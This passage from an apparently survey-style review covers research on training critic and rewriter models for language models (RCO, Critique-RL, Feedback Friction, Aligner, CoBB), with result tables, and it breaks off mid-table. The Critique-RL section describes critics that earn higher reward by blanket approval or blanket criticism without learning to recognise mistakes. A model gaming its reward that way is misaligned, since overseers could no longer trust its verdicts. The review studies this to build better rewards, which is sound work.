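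Suppose there were only two critiques, with utilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Then exp(9) is about 8,103, exp(6) is about 403, and Z is 4,253. Training would push the better critique toward 1.9 times its former probability and the other toward about a tenth. If both had a utility of 0.9, both factors would be 1, and the comparison would give the critic no training signal.

Yu and colleagues tested the critics with five base models from the LLaMA family, and GPT-4 judged whether each revision was better than the draft. The table shows the results for critics based on LLaMA-3-8B, averaged over the five base models.

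| Source of the critique | Revision preferred to draft | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | 17.10% | 42.05% |
| Direct refinement | 72.6% | 22.91% | 54.42% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, untrained | 75.8% | 25.36% | 58.11% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, trained on preferences between critiques | 72.9% | 21.91% | 60.79% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, trained with RCO | 84.3% | 32.31% | 70.97% |
| LLaMA-3-70B, untrained | 82.2% | 36.90% | 76.14% |

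RCO's lead over direct refinement is much larger than RL4F's, and it exceeded 16 points on GSM8K. The untrained 70B critic was still better in mathematics, so training didn't fully make up for the smaller critic's lack of ability. Some of the gain may come from critiques that supplied steps of the solution, since RCO rewards these just as it rewards a diagnosis.

The fourth row comes from a critic trained on Qwen's judgments of the critiques alone, not the revisions. It did better than the untrained critic on GSM8K but worse on MATH, and GPT-4 chose its revisions over the drafts less often. The two trained critics were also trained with different loss functions, so the reward may not explain the whole difference between them.

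Human evaluations gave similar results. Across 200 drafts, people preferred RCO's critiques to those of the critic trained on critique preferences by a net 8.5 percentage points, and the resulting revisions by 20.5 points. Against the untrained critic, the margins were 31.0 and 22.5 points. People therefore liked the preference-trained critic's critiques much more than the untrained critic's, but the revisions based on them were almost as far behind RCO's. Yu and colleagues found that the preference-trained critic's critiques were often thorough in their analysis but vague about what to change.

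### CTRL and Critique-RL: when to leave an answer alone

Xie and colleagues introduced CTRL in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It uses GRPO to train critics of program code and, like RL4F, rewards the critic based on the base model's revision. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of reward on mathematics problems and found that it doesn't reliably teach a critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. Such a critic can do harm, because many drafts are already right and it may find fault with them.

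They tried three rewards with Qwen2.5-3B as both critic and base model:

| Draft → revision | Correctness of the revision | Change in correctness | Bonus for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious, protecting right answers but repairing few wrong ones. These rewards are closely related because the change in correctness only subtracts the draft's score, which is the same for every critique of that draft. With the bonus for repairs, the critic became too aggressive and turned more right answers into wrong ones.

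A calculation with partly invented numbers shows why this could happen. The base model gets about 66 per cent of the GSM8K problems right. Suppose the critic can't tell which ones, and that criticism repairs 20 per cent of wrong drafts and spoils 30 per cent of right ones. If the reward is average correctness, approving everything gives 0.66 and criticising everything gives 0.34 × 0.2 + 0.66 × 0.7 = 0.53, so approval is better rewarded. With the bonus for repairs, a repaired draft counts as 1 and a right draft that stays right counts as 0.2. Approving everything then gives 0.66 × 0.2 = 0.13 and criticising everything gives 0.068 + 0.2 × 0.462 = 0.16, so criticism is better rewarded. In both cases the critic can get the higher reward without learning to recognise mistakes.

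Critique-RL therefore rewards the critic's verdict directly. In the first stage, the critic earns 1 if it correctly says whether the draft is right, and 0 otherwise. In the second stage, it maximises

R = r_revision + β₁ · r_verdict

with a penalty for moving away from the critic that the first stage produced. The first term is 1 if the revision is right. Both rewards are numbers, although the critic's output is still a written assessment with suggestions.

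Xi and colleagues compared Critique-RL with their own runs of CTRL, using critics based on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Critic | MATH, final answer right | MATH, verdict right | GSM8K, final answer right | GSM8K, verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74% | – | 75.66% | – |
| Supervised finetuning | 51.84% | 67.59% | 78.77% | 79.42% |
| CTRL | 53.86% | 71.42% | 81.35% | 83.44% |
| Critique-RL | 58.40% | 85.20% | 87.72% | 90.43% |

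Better verdicts explain only part of the gain. For the 3B critic on MATH, the first stage improved verdict accuracy from 66.5 to 78.7 per cent but raised final-answer accuracy only from 44.2 to 45.9 per cent. The second stage raised final-answer accuracy to 48.6 per cent. A critic that skipped the first stage but kept the verdict reward in the second reached 47.6 per cent, so rewarding verdicts may matter more than having two stages.

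In the row without a critic, the base model gets only one attempt, and the main comparison doesn't include direct refinement. Xi and colleagues partly address this with another comparison, in which they trained the 7B base model itself with reinforcement learning and took a majority vote over three answers. This takes about as much compute as a draft, a critique and a revision. The majority vote scored 52.39 per cent on MATH, compared with 58.40 per cent for one pass with Critique-RL.

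Before training the critic, Xi and colleagues finetuned the base model on 12,000 examples of revision so that it would follow critiques, then kept it fixed. A user of a closed model who can't do this finetuning has to rely on the model's existing ability to revise.

### Why correct criticism can fail

RL4F's samples include correct critiques that didn't help. One plan for riding a bus had no step for getting to the bus stop. The critic wrote, "You have to be at the bus stop before you can ride it." GPT-3 added a walk to the bus stop, but put it after the bus ride. The critic had found the right fault but left GPT-3 to work out where the new step belonged.

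In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested how much a critique's effect depends on the model that receives it. Using 1,000 writing tasks from WritingBench, they scored the critique itself, how closely the revision followed it, and how much the text improved, each out of 10.

| What changed | Quality of the critique | How closely the revision followed it | Improvement in the text |
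|---|---|---|---|
| Critic from 8B to 32B; Qwen3-8B revises | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Reviser from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B; same critiques | No change | +1.001 | +0.314 |

The larger critic wrote better critiques, but the 8B reviser followed them less closely. A larger reviser made more use of the same critiques. In one case, the task was to revise a martial-arts story around calligraphy. The 8B critic suggested local changes, such as adding a rival, and the 8B reviser made most of them. The 32B critic proposed a redesign that connected the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. Its critique scored higher (9.00 compared with 8.33), but the reviser adopted only scattered pieces of it. Kim and colleagues chose this case because it shows the mismatch clearly. On average, the larger critic still improved the text slightly more.

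A correct critique can also require information that the base model doesn't have, such as recent studies or exact measurements. The base model may then ignore the critique or invent the information. Models also sometimes fail to act on correct feedback even when they could. To be useful, a critique has to identify a fault and call for a change that the particular base model can make.

### Which improvements come from the critique

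A revision can improve on the draft for reasons unrelated to the critique. The base model gets a second attempt and can reread its draft, and a capable model may find the fault by itself. Kim and colleagues separated these effects by giving Qwen3-8B the same drafts with different feedback.

| Feedback | WritingBench score | Gain over the draft |
|---|---|---|
| No critique, only a request to improve | 73.30 | +0.97 |
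| The same general critique for every draft | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different draft | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B's critique of this draft | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| The trained critic's critique of this draft | 75.11 | +2.78 |

About a third of the trained critic's gain would have happened without a specific critique, compared with about two-thirds for the untrained critic, which is 15 times as large. The mismatched critiques are an especially useful control because they have the same style and length as the real ones but concern other texts. Direct refinement is a similar control in the RL4F and RCO experiments, since it shows how much the base model can improve without being told what is wrong.

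The same problem affects training. Kim and colleagues argue that a reward based only on the revision can credit a critique that the base model ignored. Their alternative, TAIScore, has a judge read the task, draft, critique and revision together. The judge gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the base model followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. During training, the critic writes four critiques of each draft, and GRPO updates the critic using their scores.

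Comparing critiques of the same draft partly solves the problem. If the base model would improve the draft by the same amount whatever the critique, all four critiques have the same expected reward and none gains an advantage on average. One critique may still precede a better revision by chance. RCO reduces the effect of chance by averaging over five revisions, while TAIScore is meant to detect it from the text of the critique.

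In direct revision, the TAIScore critic reached 75.11, compared with 74.44 for a critic rewarded only for better revisions and 74.23 for one rewarded only for the quality of its critiques. These differences are small. The reward for better revisions had only three possible values, so it often couldn't rank four critiques, and a finer scale might have narrowed the gap. A judge also can't fully establish from one revision that a critique caused the change it requested, because the base model might have made that change anyway.

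Critique-RL shows why such controls matter. Xi and colleagues used it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems. Accuracy rose from 21.63 to 30.38 per cent with Critique-RL, and to 29.75 per cent with a critic that had only supervised training. Yet the supervised critic's verdicts were right only 24 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Critique-RL. Making a second attempt may explain most of both gains, but Xi and colleagues did not test revision without a critique.

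### Critics with base models they didn't train with

Users of closed models need to know whether a critic still works when the provider replaces the base model. If critics transfer between models, users could also train a critic with a cheap open model and then use it with an expensive one. Akyürek and colleagues trained and tested RL4F only with GPT-3, so their results don't show whether a critic trained with one model works with another.

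The RCO critics transferred to a new base model. Yu and colleagues trained them with four LLaMA models and tested them with a fifth, LLaMA-3-70B. When this model revised its drafts without a critic (direct refinement), GPT-4 preferred the revision to the draft 87.5 per cent of the time. With the five RCO critics, which had 7 to 13 billion weights, the figure was 89.1 to 93.6 per cent. With the same critics before RCO training, it was 71.4 to 82.9 per cent, worse than with no critic. All the base models came from the same family, which may have made transfer easier.

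Xi and colleagues tested their 7B critics with two other base models on MATH-500:

| Critic | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.14% | 84.60% |
| Supervised finetuning | 79.20% | 85.60% |
| CTRL | 79.40% | 85.80% |
| Critique-RL | 80.34% | 86.60% |

Critique-RL's gains of 1.2 and 2.0 points amount to about six and ten problems. It gained 12.66 points on MATH with the base model it trained with. Stronger models leave less room for improvement, so the smaller gains don't necessarily mean that the critiques suited those models badly. CTRL helped the 72B model by about one problem, but that result comes from Xi and colleagues' mathematics critics rather than the original CTRL code critics.

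Kim and colleagues measured the effect of a mismatch more directly. They trained three copies of the same 8B critic, each with a different base model, and used all three to help Qwen3-8B. In this test, Qwen3-8B also trained on the revisions the critiques produced, then wrote new texts without a critic.

| Critic | WritingBench score of Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|
| None | 72.33 |
| Trained with Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 |
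| Trained with Qwen3-4B | 75.08 |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | 75.41 |
| Trained with Qwen3-8B | 75.96 |

The mismatched critics produced 63 and 76 per cent of the matched critic's gain. But both did worse than the untrained 120B critic, and only the critic trained with Qwen3-8B itself did better. Someone who can't train a critic with the actual base model might therefore do as well by prompting a larger model to write the critiques.

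## Feedback Friction: whether models act on correct feedback

RL4F's critic sometimes identified the error, but GPT-3 still made the wrong change. Researchers can measure how common such failures are by giving a model feedback they know is correct and checking whether the model applies it.

### Removing a named word

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tested a very simple correction. They gave GPT-3 models sentences with up to ten offensive words and told them to remove one, two or three of those words and change nothing else. In one example, the model had to remove "jerk" from "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot". The table shows how often the revision exactly matched the target sentence, by the model's estimated number of weights.

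| Model | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |

Only the largest models succeeded with any frequency, and even they failed more than 60 per cent of the time. When Scheurer and colleagues published the test again in 2023, no rate had changed by more than 0.6 points. The grading was strict, though. In the example, the target also has no commas, so a model that removed "jerk" but kept a comma would have failed.

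In the summarization experiments, the revising model fixed a summary's most important fault 49.6 per cent of the time with a person's comment on it and 30.8 per cent without, so the comment added about 19 percentage points.

The size threshold no longer holds. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested Qwen3-8B, which is less than a twentieth the size of the largest GPT-3. It fixed 80.8 per cent of errors planted in other models' answers when told how to, and 49.2 per cent when only asked to improve the answer. The task is different, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they show that a model doesn't need 175 billion weights to use feedback. Small models can still fail at harder tasks. Llama-3.1-8B solved none of the puzzles in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), even with feedback.

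### Ten rounds with near-ideal feedback

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, asked how close stronger models come to using all the feedback they receive. Their procedure was as follows:

1. The model under test, called the solver, answers a question.
2. If the answer is wrong, a feedback generator reads the solver's attempts, the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, a worked solution. It explains what went wrong without giving the answer, and a filter masks the answer if it appears anyway.
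3. The solver reads all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, then tries again. This continues for up to ten rounds or until the answer is right.

The solvers were Llama-3.3 70B, Llama-4 Scout, Llama-4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback. The nine tasks were two sets of mathematics problems, two sets of factual questions, three multiple-choice exams and two kinds of multiplication.

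Right answers leave the loop, so accuracy can't fall, and the test isolates the solver's response to feedback on wrong ones.

All the solvers improved, mostly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the ceiling, the accuracy an ideal solver would reach by using all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best solvers finished 15 to 25 points below it. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, they finished 3 to 8 points below. Both versions of Claude became almost perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers. When the same digits represented base-16 numbers, no solver exceeded 20 per cent accuracy, although the feedback was also worse on this task.

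Detailed feedback worked better than a bare verdict. With Maverick, it raised final accuracy from about 47 to 73.3 per cent on AIME and from about 86 to 96.5 per cent on GPQA.

The clearest evidence of friction is the GPQA score when the solver was told only that its answer was wrong. That feedback was correct and easy to act on. Each question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt, even with no knowledge of science. Maverick still missed about 14 per cent of the questions after ten rounds. Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern in other multiple-choice tests, where models kept returning to one or two options.

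### Separating resistance from poor feedback

A generator with the answer key can still write bad feedback. In one question, a homeowner missed two insurance payments before a fire. The correct answer depended on the insurer having a duty to pay anyway, but GPT-4.1 mini told the solver to consider how the missed payments affected that duty, which led away from the answer.

Jiang and colleagues therefore read failed cases and divided them into resistance to feedback, poor feedback and other problems, such as ambiguous questions. OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the questions Claude still answered wrongly at the end. Two people checked a sample of its labels and agreed with 96 per cent of them.

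| Test | Claude 3.7: resistance | Claude 3.7: poor feedback | With extended thinking: resistance | With extended thinking: poor feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general exam) | 64.6% | 28.0% | 62.8% | 30.8% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 72.4% | 25.0% | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| GPQA | 100% | 0% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Resistance was the most common cause in every row, but the highest percentages are based on few problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and the GPQA percentages for extended thinking are consistent with six cases of resistance and one of poor feedback.

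"Resistance" also suggests that the solver could have used the feedback, but the label covers both ignoring usable advice and being unable to follow it. One published example is less clear-cut. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama-4 Scout answered wheat. GPT-4.1 mini wrote that an earlier crop had been the catalyst and recommended checking the historical timeline, but Scout answered wheat again. It should have dropped that option, but the feedback didn't supply the missing fact, and Scout had no way to look it up.

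This ambiguity may also affect the ceiling. Jiang and colleagues give no formula for it, but it presumably excludes problems where they attributed the failure to poor feedback. If so, attributing more failures to poor feedback would lower the ceiling and narrow the gap.

### Possible causes and partial remedies

Jiang and colleagues tested four explanations and found little support for any of them.

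| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Compare the probability of the first answer's tokens with later improvement | Confidence predicted whether the first answer was right, but not how much the solver improved |
| Familiar subjects | Compare accuracy with Wikipedia page views for the subjects and answers | No consistent pattern |
| Long calculations | Compare five-digit with six-digit multiplication | Scout improved more on the six-digit problems |
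| A core of stubborn questions | Count the questions that all three Llama models failed, as a share of those that any of them failed | 35.7% on AIME, 6.9% on GPQA, 0.7% on five-digit multiplication |

Most of these results are correlations, and several come from a single solver. They make each explanation less likely as a general cause but don't rule it out in particular cases.

Another possible cause is the failed answer, which stays in the solver's prompt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six small models became more likely to repeat a failed tool call after seeing it fail. When they always chose the most probable token, they reproduced the call exactly in 19 per cent of cases after the failure, compared with none before it. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the prompt, and the error message had little influence. The same might happen with a wrong option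 on an exam, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test feedback without the earlier attempts.

Feedback Friction tests two remedies with the Llama-4 models. The first raises the temperature by 0.15 each round, which makes a model's word choices more random. The answers became more varied but hardly more accurate. The second keeps the rising temperature, has the solver generate 25 answers per round, and picks one at random from those it has not already tried. This helped more, although some of the gain may come from the extra attempts, and accuracy stayed below the ceiling. On a four-option question, this method is likely to keep failing only if the right option rarely appears among the 25 answers.

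A user of a closed model can reject old answers in this way, but only when there is a way to tell they were wrong. Training can address the problem more directly. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations with a teacher that knew the solution, rewarding the model when it reached the right answer. On HardMath2, a difficult mathematics test, the trained model used feedback almost as well as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts helped only slightly. The untrained models tended to repeat their first answers.

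Klissarov and colleagues also found that GPT-5 left many hard problems unsolved after several rounds with an informed teacher. They don't report a ceiling, so some of these problems may have been too difficult.

Adding detail to the feedback doesn't reliably help either. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, GPT-5-Thinking solved 68 per cent of the puzzles with the best combination of prompt and feedback. With a different prompt, its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more informative.

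### Feedback from users

Don-Yehiya and colleagues report more favourable results. They took 500 answers by OpenAI's o3 and had Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty versions of each, one for each of four kinds of error, giving 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts is missing its condition, so it deletes every account. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote short feedback on each error in the style of a user.

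They also collected 1,000 answers that real users had criticised in conversations with chatbots. They kept only criticism that would apply to anyone asking the same question, not personal requests such as one for a vegan version of a recipe.

The large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and the small one (Qwen3-8B) revised each answer once with the feedback and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision resolved the issue. The last column is calculated from the other two.

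| Model and type of error | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real criticism | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, real criticism | 26% | 53% | 36% |

(For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7 and 77.9 per cent instead of the figures in its tables.)

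The rise from 70 to 89 per cent for real criticism is much less certain than the rise for planted errors, partly because the judge's agreement with humans was much weaker. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the decisions of the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real criticism. The judge was also checking whether a revision addressed the user's complaint, which isn't always the same as whether it was correct.

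When the same judge compared the two kinds of revision directly, it often preferred those written without feedback. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of answers that had received real criticism, it chose the version written without feedback 55.4 per cent of the time and the version written with feedback 32.5 per cent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed with feedback but not without it. The judge chose the corrected answer in only 54.6 per cent of these cases, which the researchers attribute to a preference for better style over corrected content.

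This matters for training critics such as RCO's, whose reward comes from a judge model that compares drafts with revisions. If the judge misses substantive corrections, the critic may learn to ask for polish instead.

### Why the two experiments differ

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure how much feedback adds to a single revision, while Jiang and colleagues measure what remains unsolved after up to ten rounds. Feedback can help a lot and still leave some problems unsolved. Even with feedback, Gemini 3 Flash left 4.4 per cent of planted errors and 11 per cent of real complaints unresolved.

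The feedback in the user study was also easier to follow. For planted errors, the feedback usually contained the correction, as in "You put < instead of >", so the model only had to edit an otherwise good answer. Jiang and colleagues withheld the final answer, so the solver had to find it on a problem it had already failed. Some of the difference may come from the newer models.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested less explicit feedback on a sample of the planted errors. Telling the models only that something was wrong produced about a third of the full gain for both. Identifying the problem without giving the fix produced about two-thirds of the gain for Gemini 3 Flash and half for Qwen3-8B. Much of the benefit therefore came from the feedback's content rather than the signal to try again.

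### The dispute over self-correction

A capable model may still need a critic, even if it can fix most planted errors without help. By 2023, several papers had reported that models could improve their reasoning by criticising their own answers. But *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these gains depended on using an answer key to stop revising as soon as an answer was right.

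| Model and test | First answer | Up to two revisions, with answer key | Two revisions, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so if GPT-3.5 had guessed among the options it hadn't tried, two more attempts would have corrected half its wrong answers and raised its score to 87.9 per cent. The answer key can therefore account for nearly all of the gain to 89.7 per cent. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

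Huang and colleagues also objected to unequal comparisons. On GSM8K, a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0 per cent with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2 per cent. For a sentence-writing task, an earlier paper had put clearer instructions in the request for feedback than in the original prompt. When the original prompt included clear instructions, the first answers scored 81.8 per cent and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1 per cent.

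Later work narrowed the claim. Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of loss in Gemini 1.5 Flash, but training turned it into a small gain. Klissarov and colleagues note that reasoning models criticise and revise their work before answering, so even their first answer may include some self-correction. They also report that a model trained to predict the teacher's critiques can correct itself without the teacher.

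Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3 per cent of planted errors without feedback, which is further evidence that self-correction has improved. But every answer in that test contained an error, so the test couldn't measure how often the model would have made a correct answer wrong, which was the main problem in 2023.

### What the corrector must know

For faulty drafts, a rough estimate of a critic's benefit is

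gain ≈ (1 − s) · q · a

where s is the share of drafts that the base model can repair without help, q is the share of the remaining drafts on which the critic's feedback is correct, and a is the chance that correct feedback leads to a repair. For Gemini 3 Flash and real criticism, s is 0.70. If all the users were right, a is about 0.63 and the gain is 0.30 × 1 × 0.63, or 19 points. A critic that was right only half the time would add about 9.5 points, assuming that its mistakes did no harm.

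As base models improve, s rises and a critic has less to add, unless it can supply something the base model lacks. Every source of feedback in these experiments had such an advantage. Jiang and colleagues' generator had the answer key, Gemini 3 Flash had planted the errors itself, and the users knew what they wanted. Klissarov and colleagues show that the advantage can be information alone, since their teacher can be the same model as the student but with access to the solution.

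A small critic without extra information has to rely on its own ability. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini gave each other feedback. GPT-5 mini solved 62.5 per cent of the OmniMath problems by itself. GPT-5 solved 74.5 per cent with GPT-5 mini's feedback and 82.8 per cent with right-or-wrong verdicts from an answer key. On easier tasks, feedback from the other model worked slightly better than the verdicts.

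To help with an ordinary reasoning problem, then, a small critic must find mistakes that a much larger model misses. It is more likely to help when it can read test results, or when it has learned something in training that isn't in the base model's prompt, such as a user's preferences or an unstated rule of the task. Even a stronger base model can't reliably infer preferences it hasn't been told.

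Even then, the base model has to act on the information. Training the critic with that base model can raise a, and a rewriter doesn't need the base model to act on feedback.

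## Aligner and other models that rewrite the large model's answer

A rewriter is a small model that revises a much larger model's answer to produce the final one, and it must fix the faults without making the rest worse.

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained rewriters with 2, 7 and 13 billion weights to make chatbot answers more helpful and less harmful. They trained each rewriter once and used it with 11 base models, three of them closed.

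### Questions, answers and corrections

Each training example consists of a question x, an original answer y₀ and a corrected answer y*. Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 questions, generated answers with eight open models, and ended up with about 50,000 training examples.

GPT-4 wrote about 43 per cent of the corrections, paid annotators wrote 27 per cent, and Llama2-70B-Chat, an open model, wrote 7 per cent. The published figures don't account for the other 23 per cent. Some of these may be answers that Ji and colleagues kept unchanged because they already met the project's principles.

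The annotators first wrote a harmless answer and then a correction that was also helpful. GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat were instructed to neutralise harmful content with as few changes as possible, add no outside information, and leave harmless answers alone. Aligner's corrections often add advice anyway, probably because it was trained on the human examples.

The instructions also mention a critique that explains how the answer breaks the rules. The published template has spaces only for the question and the answer, so it is unclear whether the two models ever received one. If they did, language feedback helped to produce the labels, as it does in ILF. Aligner itself trains without critiques, using the loss

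L = −log p_θ(y* | x, y₀)

This is ordinary supervised finetuning with the draft added to the input. Ji and colleagues justify it with the composition formula, in which the sum over all drafts is at least as large as the term for any one of them:

p(y* | x) ≥ p_θ(y* | x, y₀) · p₀(y₀ | x)

If the base model writes this draft with probability 0.3 and the rewriter turns it into y* with probability 0.6, the two produce y* at least 18 per cent of the time. Training raises only the second probability, so it doesn't require the base model's weights.

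### Copying first, then correcting

Training has two stages. In the first, the label is the original answer, so the rewriter learns to copy. In the second, the label is the corrected answer, so it learns when and how to change the original. Ji and colleagues tried the first stage with 2, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the data. Starting with the copying stage improved the final results, but they found it hard to determine the best amount of data for it.

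The idea comes from residual networks, in which each block of layers learns what to add to its input instead of computing the whole output from scratch. A rewriter that can already copy the large model's answer has a usable answer from the start. It only needs to learn the difference between a poor answer and a better one, which may take less knowledge than answering the question.

One published example shows both behaviours. A user demands the model's social security number to steal its identity, and Llama2-70B-Chat refuses. The 7B Aligner copies most of the refusal word for word, then adds advice on protecting one's own personal information.

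To test whether correcting is easier than answering, Ji and colleagues finetuned Alpaca-7B, an open model, on the same data and compared it with the original Alpaca-7B plus Aligner. They scored each comparison as

score = (wins − losses) / all comparisons

The combination with Aligner scored +23.1 per cent on helpfulness and +0.4 per cent on harmlessness. This supports the idea for helpfulness, although the combination also used a second model and more computation per answer.

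### Results with 11 base models

The table shows how the 7B Aligner's corrected answers scored compared with the originals. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA consist of questions that invite harmful answers, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions.

| Base model | BeaverTails, helpfulness | BeaverTails, harmlessness | HarmfulQA, helpfulness | HarmfulQA, harmlessness | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
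| GPT-4 | +18.6% | +25.8% | +16.3% | +28.0% | −1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | +9.3% | +9.3% | +8.4% | +7.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 2 | +58.4% | +30.3% | +69.4% | +42.1% | +2.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | +34.9% | +47.0% | +38.2% | +70.7% | +11.8% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +5.2% | +2.4% | −6.6% | +4.1% | +9.1% |
| Average of all 11 | +27.6% | +21.2% | +16.1% | +26.4% | +4.0% |

(The other six were open models: Beaver-7B, three sizes of Vicuna and two smaller Llama2-Chat models.)

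Averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, the 7B Aligner scored +21.9 per cent on helpfulness and +23.8 per cent on harmlessness. The 68.9 per cent for helpfulness in the paper's abstract is the average of two other tests, on empathy and summarising dialogues. Model size made little difference, with the 2B Aligner averaging +17.9 and +21.6 per cent and the 13B one +20.2 and +26.0 per cent.

These scores are the percentage of answers the rewriter improved minus the percentage it damaged, so they don't measure how many harmful answers it fixed. A score of +27 per cent could mean that it improved 27 per cent of the answers and damaged none, or improved 50 per cent and damaged 23 per cent.

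GPT-4 made the comparisons, with human checks, and may have favoured a style it had helped to teach. However, people who compared a sample of the 2B Aligner's corrections without knowing which answers were which gave similar scores. Length doesn't fully explain the gains either. Claude 2's very short answers more than tripled in length, but Alpaca-7B's stayed about the same and Llama2-70B-Chat's became shorter.

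Prompting GPT-4 to criticise and revise its own answers scored +26.6 per cent on helpfulness and +15.3 per cent on harmlessness. The 7B Aligner scored +17.5 per cent on helpfulness and +26.9 per cent on harmlessness. Self-criticism was therefore the better choice for a user who cared mainly about helpfulness, and it required no training.

Ji and colleagues also gave the trained Aligner an instruction at inference time, such as to prioritise empathy. With GPT-4 as the base model, this improved empathy by a further 17.7 per cent and helpfulness by 21.7 per cent, but harmlessness by only 0.2 per cent. They call the instruction "feedback", but it states a general priority and doesn't identify a fault in a particular answer.

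### CoBB: pairs of wrong and right reasoning

In *Learning to Correct for QA Reasoning with Black-box LLMs*, Kim, Kim and Yang (2024) present CoBB, a method that trains a fairly small open model to read a closed model's reasoning about a question and write a corrected version.

The training examples are pairs of wrong and right reasoning. As in self-corrective learning, a few attempts at each question give many possible pairs. CoBB trains on a subset that is as statistically similar to the whole collection as possible.

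There are too many possible subsets to check each one, so CoBB searches with a genetic algorithm. It starts with several candidate subsets, keeps the best, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats. Unlike self-corrective learning, which judges each pair separately, CoBB judges the subset as a whole, which should prevent a few kinds of question or mistake from dominating the training.

CoBB also uses a different loss from Aligner, which is trained only to make the corrected answer more likely. CoBB is trained to make the right reasoning more likely relative to the wrong reasoning. This could matter because the two versions may share most of their words, so a rewriter trained only on the right one may still give a high probability to copying the mistake.

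Kim, Kim and Yang report that, on several question-answering benchmarks, CoBB is significantly more accurate than the best competing methods of adapting closed models. CoBB is trained on whether the reasoning was right or wrong, so it is another example of a rewriter improving without language feedback.

### Does a critique help a rewriter?

Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, tested this more directly, on summaries that contained factual errors. Their method has three steps:

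1. **Detect.** A small model called MiniCheck compares each sentence of the summary with the source document. If every sentence passes, the summary stays as it is.
2. **Criticise.** For each sentence that fails, a critic quotes the faulty words, explains the error and suggests a fix.
3. **Refine.** A rewriter reads the document, the summary and all the critiques, and makes the corrections.

For example, if a summary gave the wrong year for a new school exam, the critique would quote the year, point out that the document gives a different one, and suggest replacing it.

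Wadhwa and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as critics and rewriters on critiques and revisions written by GPT-4. They also tested GPT-4 in both roles without finetuning. In the version without critiques, the rewriter still revised only the summaries flagged in the detection step, but it received only a general instruction to improve factual consistency.

The table shows how often GPT-4 scored the revision above or below the draft, and how many more summaries passed the detector after revision. The test summaries come from TofuEval (267) and UltraChat (272).

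| Rewriter and test | Better / worse, no critique | Better / worse, with critique | Rise in summaries passing, no critique | Rise in summaries passing, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
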